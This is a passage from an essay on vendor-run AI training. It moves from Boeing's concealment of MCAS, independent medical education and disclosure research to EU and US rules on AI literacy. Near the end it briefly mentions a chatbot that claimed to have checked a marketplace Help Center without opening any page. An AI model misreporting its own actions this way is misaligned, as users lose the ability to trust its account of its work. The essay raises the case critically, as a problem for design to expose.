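At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim. Boeing says it never hid MCAS and repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about it by name. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, sometimes calling it new, but argues that Boeing's general description obscured how much MCAS mattered.

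MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move it by 2.5 degrees. A few hours later, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

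Boeing's chief executive later said that the manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, without unnecessary detail about its systems. Boeing had assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would recognise it as a familiar stabiliser problem and respond within four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal documents but, as far as the committee could find, never told the FAA. No rule required it to, according to a passage from the report quoted in Business Jet Traveler, but the committee called the silence inexcusable.

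Some airlines wanted more training than Boeing was offering. In June 2017, one was considering a three-hour simulator session for its pilots. Forkner told the airline that once the engines were running, the only difference in procedure was that the landing gear handle had no "off" position. According to the committee, he talked one customer out of simulator training. He later boasted to a colleague that such calls saved Boeing a lot of money. Boeing had already given his team an award for helping to develop the Level B training.

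The fraud cases against Boeing and Forkner ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and the department put the prosecution on hold. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022. In 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. They then reached a new agreement, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the department's request.

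### Harm from the design and harm from silence

It is unclear whether Boeing could have prevented the crashes by telling pilots everything about MCAS without changing it. On 10 November 2018, after the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a message describing the software, and the second crash came four months later. However, on the flight before the first crash, a Lion Air crew with the same manuals had landed safely after MCAS activated. Three flights are too few to show how much the information helped, but a written description was evidently not enough to make the aircraft safe.

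Practice might have helped more, as it did in the flight-simulator experiments on automation failures. In the MAX crashes, a faulty sensor set off many warnings at once, and the pilots had to work out which to deal with first. In January 2020, Boeing itself recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The *New York Times*, which the committee cites, reported that pilots in recent tests had used the wrong procedures in emergencies.

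Boeing had already built a better version of MCAS for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls. Even pilots who didn't know about that version would have had a much better chance of regaining control. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) notes that relying on a single sensor went against long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. The design therefore probably did more direct harm than leaving MCAS out of the manual.

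But the silence also shielded the design from scrutiny. In 2015 the FAA's training evaluators in Seattle doubted that computer lessons would be enough and listed six systems that might call for more training, but MCAS was not on the list. If they had known about the redesign and the ten-second test, they might have demanded simulator sessions, which could have exposed the fault while Boeing still had time to fix it. Hiding a product's limits from people who could insist on changes can do more damage than hiding them from users.

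### What carries over to AI training

AI vendors face the same pressure to keep training short, even without a contract like Southwest's, because customers prefer courses that take less staff time. For an employer with 5,000 staff whose time costs $50 an hour, choosing a chatbot with a one-hour course over a rival with a five-hour course would save $1 million.

Buyers can also adopt the seller's minimum training requirement as their own. Harrison required no more supervised operations than Intuitive did, and an employer that treats a vendor's badge as proof of skill does something similar. Some buyers may not want the responsibility that comes with knowing more. The Washington State Hospital Association supported Intuitive in court, arguing that hospitals are not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. But some customers do want more training, as the airlines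 that asked about simulators did, and a vendor can either provide it or talk them out of it.

The closest parallel with AI may be a product that changes after its maker has decided what to teach. Boeing approved a more powerful MCAS on the same day that it asked to remove MCAS from the manual. AI vendors often update their models and usually present each update as an improvement. Suppose an update causes a chatbot that used to look up prices online to sometimes answer from memory. An employee who learned to trust its prices before the update would have no reason to start checking them, and a short lesson on "what's new" might omit the change because it doesn't sound like a feature.

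Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Pilots and surgeons are already trained professionals when the maker teaches them, so a brief course on a new machine can sometimes be reasonable, but many people who take an AI course are beginners. Pilots and surgeons also need approval before they can work, whereas most people can start using a chatbot at work without passing any test. That approval gives someone the power to refuse, but it doesn't guarantee adequate training, since the FAA accepted Level B and Harrison accepted two operations.

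Investigators also examine plane crashes, recovering flight data, interviewing staff and publishing what they find. Two similar crashes within five months made the fault in MCAS hard to ignore. People rarely investigate an AI's mistakes this way when the mistake is a wrong figure in a report or an omission from a summary.

Most chatbot errors are also far less dangerous, and users have more time to catch them. A pilot had seconds to deal with MCAS, so reading about it was a poor substitute for practice. Someone reading a chatbot's summary of a lease can open the lease and look for the break clause, so a written list of what the chatbot tends to miss could be quite useful. Users lose some of this advantage when an AI agent sends emails or changes files on its own, because they may see a mistake only after it has done damage.

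Practice is also much cheaper with AI than with aircraft, because an exercise with planted errors needs no special equipment. Airlines, by contrast, could fairly object that there were too few simulators for thousands of pilots.

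## Independent teaching, disclosure rules and legal duties

Practice with planted errors is cheap enough that someone with nothing to sell could provide it. Medicine has had independent teachers for more than 40 years. Companies in the field have also been allowed to pay for courses they don't control, and have had to disclose their interests. More recently, governments have started to check AI courses and write AI training into law.

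### Visits from educators with no product

Academic detailing copies the drug company's sales visit. An independent educator, often a pharmacist, visits a doctor and asks how they treat a condition. The educator then presents the evidence on one or two points, suggests an alternative to a drug the doctor uses too often, and returns to follow up.

In *Improving drug-therapy decisions through educational outreach* (1983), Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai randomly assigned 435 doctors to receive visits and leaflets, leaflets alone, or neither. The visits and leaflets together cut prescribing of three overused groups of drugs by 14% compared with doctors who received nothing, while leaflets alone had no detectable effect. One of the targets was propoxyphene, the painkiller whose sales were unaffected when its manufacturer had to send out representatives with warnings.

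Later trials found smaller effects. O'Brien and colleagues (2007) reviewed 69 of them in *Educational outreach visits* for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The typical visit increased how often doctors followed the educators' recommendations by 5.6 percentage points. For prescribing, the typical increase was 4.8 points, and results were fairly consistent, with the middle half between 3 and 6.5 points.

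Soumerai and Avorn later estimated that such a programme saved about two dollars on drugs for every dollar it cost. Public insurers and health systems fund these programmes because they already pay for the drugs and save money when doctors choose cheaper ones.

An AI version would need a payer with a similar interest, and the employer is the obvious candidate. An educator could spend an hour with an accounts team, ask what they use the chatbot for, show them three invoices it has summarised, one of them wrongly, and return two months later with new ones. To take invented figures, suppose this costs $150 a person, including staff time, and each person gets 20 wrong answers a year that matter. If the visits made people 5 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer, each person would catch one more error a year. That would be well worth $150 if the error was in a contract, but not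 if it was in a routine email. Nobody has shown that the effect on doctors would carry over to people using chatbots.

Employers could also get a vendor's course for free, and many would. Governments could pay instead, as the AFT has asked, but the British and American programmes suggest that governments may want adoption as much as vendors do.

Independent teachers would find it hard to keep up with new models. A pharmacist can use the same evidence about a painkiller for years, but a teacher's list of a chatbot's weak points might be out of date in months. A course could teach skills that change slowly, such as checking a quotation against its source, just once. Error rates for particular tasks change with every update, so an independent laboratory would have to remeasure them each time and send learners the results.

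### What universities and charities teach

Some independent AI courses already exist. Finland's Elements of AI, a free introduction to the basic concepts, dates from 2018. More than a million people have completed it, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief by Velasco, Pal and Schneider for the think tank interface. In Germany, the AI Campus platform offers free courses on AI and on European AI law.

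The University of Texas at Austin ran a 14-week series of online lectures in autumn 2023, which Biswas, Fussell and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*. The 788 people who signed up included staff from across the university and 25 people from outside it. The lectures covered how AI works, misinformation, bias and employment, which a vendor that wanted people to start using its tools quickly would probably skip. Some people who attended without credit had hoped to learn how to use AI tools.

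The course shows that independence doesn't fix the problem of measurement. The course team did not test whether anyone had become better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Instead, at the end of the course, participants rated their current skills and their skills as they remembered them from before it. All ten ratings rose, by 1 to 1.4 points on a five-point scale. But people who have just spent a term on something tend to believe they have learned from it, and most respondents were students who had to complete the survey for their grade. Live attendance fell from 387 to 170.

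A course by the university teacher Aleksey Komissarov follows the recommendations from the simulator experiments much more closely. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes how learners decide for each AI output whether to accept it, verify it or pass the question to a human expert. They also learn to recognise "boundary" tasks, for which AI isn't suitable, and encounter AI failures in the exercises instead of only hearing about them.

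Komissarov bases the case for these exercises on persuasion research, which finds that people resist misleading arguments better after meeting a weakened version of them. In that research, the protection often extends to arguments the lesson didn't cover. But the Berlin trainees learned to watch for one kind of failure and still fell for another, so a course shouldn't count on that wider protection. Komissarov reports only informal observations of students and says the approach is untested for AI. Even this course had a vendor's product as a co-teacher, Anthropic's Claude, which spoke to the class through a voice system.

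### Company money and independent content

Companies have more money for teaching than universities do. The rules for American doctors' continuing education are meant to allow the use of that money without letting companies write the lessons. Doctors usually need credits from accredited courses to keep their licences, so the accreditors have real power. Under the 2020 standards of the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education, a drug or device company can pay for a course but can't be an accredited provider or control the content. The organiser must tell learners who paid and keep marketing out of the teaching.

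Company employees can't normally teach on these courses, but they can show doctors how to use a medical device safely if they don't recommend whether or when to use it. AI training could divide the teaching the same way. The vendor's staff, who know a new feature best, could teach people how it works, and independent teachers could cover which jobs to give it and how to check the results. OpenAI and Anthropic now each cover both subjects in a single course.

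There is little evidence on whether the medical rules keep out bias. Cervero and He reviewed the research for the accreditation council in 2008 and found no studies good enough to show whether industry money biased accredited courses. *Commercial influence and learner-perceived commercial bias in continuing medical education* (Steinman et al., 2010) examined 213 courses run by one Californian university. On average, 97% of respondents saw no commercial bias, and they were no more likely to see it in company-funded courses than in the others.

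The rules might work, but doctors' failure to notice bias is weak evidence that there was none, because doctors also gave good ratings to sales visits that left out serious harms.

In *Hypoactive sexual desire disorder* (2015), Meixel, Yanchar and Fugh-Berman examined 14 accredited, industry-funded online courses about low sexual desire in women. The courses taught that the condition was common and underdiagnosed, and that it was a problem that men had drugs for sexual difficulties while women did not. These messages could prepare doctors to want a drug before anyone was allowed to advertise one, and a rule against promoting products does little to prevent that.

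Likewise, a course can follow the teachers' academy's rule of neutrality between AI tools and still assume that everyone should use AI. An accreditor could catch this only by checking whether the course teaches when not to use AI, for example by requiring every course to include a task that learners should do without it. People can use a chatbot without any credits, so accreditation would matter only if employers or governments refused to pay for unaccredited courses.

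### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is appealing partly because it costs almost nothing. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested its effects in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). One group of students estimated the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who could examine the jars closely gave them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

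| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16 | $20 | $24 |
| Average guess | $14 | $17 | $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more when they knew that the other person had been told about their incentive. The students who were guessing discounted the advice further, but not enough to offset the exaggeration, and they earned less than students who had been told nothing. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect, or because they feel that a fair warning has freed them from the duty to be impartial.

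The second reason is more worrying for AI courses. A vendor that has told learners "AI can make mistakes" may feel it has done its duty and spend the rest of the course on what the product does well. The first reason fits less well, since learners generally know who makes ChatGPT, and a sentence saying so would hardly change how OpenAI writes its lessons.

Estimating the coins in a jar is also a simple case, because advice can only be too high or too low. Learners can't tell which lessons a course is missing from the vendor's name on it. The vendor would help them more by disclosing facts about the product, such as the five tasks on which users most often report errors.

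Disclosure works better when the adviser can still avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict of interest often avoided having one. A vendor can't avoid the conflict because it sells the product, but a union, charity or university can turn down the vendor's money.

### Britain's benchmark for industry courses

An outside body can also inspect the vendors' courses. For the AI Skills Boost programme, the British agency Skills England wrote a benchmark of the skills people need to use simple AI tools at work, and the programme's courses had to meet it. According to the UK government, the benchmark includes these four skills:

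- understanding the risks and consequences of using AI
- creating prompts and adapting settings
- using simple dashboards to interpret trends in data
- automating routine tasks

Three of the four are about using the tool to get work done. The first could include spotting wrong answers, but a course could also cover it with just a slide on privacy and bias. Skills England developed the benchmark with industry experts, who know what employers want but may share the vendors' view of what counts as a skill.

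The larger weakness is that the assessors compared courses with the benchmark but didn't test what learners had learned. Everyone who completes an approved course gets a badge confirming that they have learned all the foundation skills, but showing that they have would require testing them independently.

Skills England could close much of this gap without testing ten million people. It could ask each company to let an independent tester give a few hundred randomly chosen graduates some AI answers with planted errors, and publish the two acceptance rates. Courses whose graduates did no better on this test than untrained colleagues would lose their approval. The testing would cost little compared with the programme. However, some companies would probably withdraw their courses rather than take part, and the government relies on those companies for nearly all its free teaching.

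### What companies promised the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to help citizens understand the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of the technology. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that they had kept their word on 30 points. Four of these bear on training:

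| What the company had promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
| Report its model's limitations | 12 |
| Support training that helps students and workers benefit from AI | 8 |
| Help citizens understand AI, including its limitations | 0 |

Half the companies supported training, but the researchers weren't satisfied that any company had helped the public understand what AI can't do. OpenAI scored highest overall, with 25 of 30 points, but missed the points for limitations and public understanding. Wang and colleagues write that market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities.

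Some of the 16 companies may have failed only because they did not publicise what they did, since the researchers gave no credit when they found no suitable document. The standard may also be too strict, given that all 16 failed it, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements across all 30 points. Most of the vendor courses now in use appeared after 2024, and Anthropic's exercises in finding errors might well earn the point today.

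More basically, the pledge failed because the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept it. Nobody defined what helping citizens understand would involve, so a company could believe it had kept the promise by publishing a blog post. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report publicly what they did. For this promise, a company could report how well a sample of its users caught wrong answers before and after its course.

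### Europe's duty to teach AI literacy

The European Union has gone further than any other jurisdiction by making AI literacy a legal duty. Since February 2025, Article 4 of its AI Act has applied to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. The original wording required both to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

That wording lasted less than 18 months. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Members of the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for amendments that kept an obligation on companies, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The compromise took effect on 27 July 2026.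 Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its preamble that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. That is a fair point for a business such as a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its posters. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the change as pragmatic, though the platform offers courses that help companies comply and so benefits from the duty remaining in force.

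The amendment changed less for the people taking the courses than the argument over it suggests, because the old duty did not require anyone to test learners either. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of answers published in 2025, says that companies need not measure what employees know and need no certificate, only perhaps an internal record of the training. It also says that just asking staff to read a product's instructions might not be enough, and that people who use ChatGPT to write advertising copy should learn about specific risks such as invented facts.

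An employer could therefore meet much of this duty by assigning a vendor's free course, adding some notes on how the company uses AI, and keeping a record of who completed it. In that case, vendors would gain students without having to change what they teach. National authorities have been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, and the Commission has said penalties are more likely when a lack of training leads to an incident. This gives employers some reason to care about results, but only for mistakes that someone notices and traces back to the training.

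Velasco and colleagues find no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, achieves what Article 4 requires. They attribute this to companies' motives, since corporate courses aim at productivity while the law deals with how systems fail. They also point to the lack of a minimum standard for courses and a good way to measure learning.

The proposal sets three levels of training according to how people use AI, with the most demanding for those who oversee high-risk systems. The structure is sensible, but it requires an assessment of competence only at the top level. For ordinary users, who make up most of a vendor's students, employers would need only a training record and a written explanation of why the training fits the job, so they would still be counting completions, though with better documentation.

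Velasco and colleagues are more persuasive on certificates. They want Europe to develop a validated test before it certifies workers, because certificates without one would reward courses that merely look rigorous. In November, Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reported a plan to certify students, so Europe may not wait for such a test, at least in education. Two weeks later, the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026) announced that ministers had agreed that people of all ages need to engage critically with AI. A certificate could serve that aim if students had to catch some errors to earn it.

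### Stronger rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act is much more specific about systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that can reduce that accuracy, and the system's intended purpose. These are roughly the facts that vendors' courses leave out. An employer who received them for a hiring tool could build a good lesson around them.

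Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it ("automation bias"), and decide in a particular case not to use it. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The awareness requirement is weak because a company could satisfy its wording with a paragraph in a manual, and because explaining automation bias only partly reduced it in Skitka's flight experiment. The right not to use the system could matter more, if managers don't punish people for exercising it.

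9am.works (2026), a site for freelancers, reports that the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A general chatbot that summarises a lease isn't high-risk, so even after those dates its vendor won't have to give the user an accuracy figure.

### American rules on software and claims

The United States has no general duty to teach AI literacy, but some of its laws affect what vendors must disclose. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on it. The Food and Drug Administration loosened its guidance in January 2026, saying it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one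 option makes clinical sense.

The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the reasons will do so, and do it well. The trial with 46 physicians casts doubt on this, because the physicians usually switched to the model's wrong answer once they had found a source for it.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about any product. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general text, because the company had built it for academic writing. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without evidence.

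A vendor that told learners its chatbot was 98% accurate would face the same risk, which is a useful restraint, but a vendor can also avoid that risk by giving no figure. The commission can treat an omission as deceptive if it leaves customers with a false impression, though a general warning to check outputs helps the vendor defend itself here too. The law therefore does more to discourage vendors from publishing unreliable error rates than to encourage them to publish reliable ones. A regulator could change this by protecting vendors that publish honest measurements, with the date, the model and the method, even if a later update makes the figures wrong.

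### Changing the product instead of the user

Tanya Donska, a software designer, disputes the assumption behind all these remedies that users need teaching. In *The UK Is Training 10 Million People to Use AI* (2026), she argues that a product that needs a course has a design fault, and that courses let companies leave the fault in place. When people give up on a product, she says, product teams blame resistance to change and build a training programme.

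Her main example is an internal data platform at Deutsche Telekom, where a redesign raised the share of staff using it from 25% to 68% in three months without any training. That figure measures adoption, and better menus may well explain the increase. But people accept a chatbot's outdated fee schedule because asking was easy and the answer looked right, not because the interface was hard to navigate. A smoother interface could make that problem worse.

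The argument is stronger when it concerns errors. If a vendor could easily prevent a mistake but instead teaches a million customers to look out for it, the vendor has passed its own work on to them. It has also passed on the blame, since customers who took the course can't say that nobody warned them. Better design could help in cases like the chatbot that claimed to have checked the marketplace's Help Center. The vendor's software records whether the chatbot has opened a web page, so it could display "no page opened for this answer" beside the fees, and customers wouldn't need a lesson about this error.

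Design changes also reach people who never take a course. Suppose one user in ten takes a course that halves the number of wrong answers they accept. If all users had accepted equally many wrong answers before the course, the total would fall by 5%. A design change that prevented one in ten wrong answers for every user would reduce the total by about 10%.

The reply is that a vendor can't design away errors that depend on what the user needs. A lease summary may be fine for someone curious about the rent but dangerous for a tenant who plans to leave early, and the software may be unable to detect which of them is reading. A lawyer who files a brief is also responsible to the court for its citations, however the software displayed them. And because people use several AI products, the habit of opening the source helps them in more places than a good label in one product.

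Vendors control the design as well as the course, so the conflict of interest remains. Features that make people stop and think have often made them like a product less, which will also concern a company that worries about course completions. But a regulator or a journalist can check a design more easily than a course. Anyone can ask a chatbot for a price, see whether it looked the price up, and check whether the screen shows this accurately.
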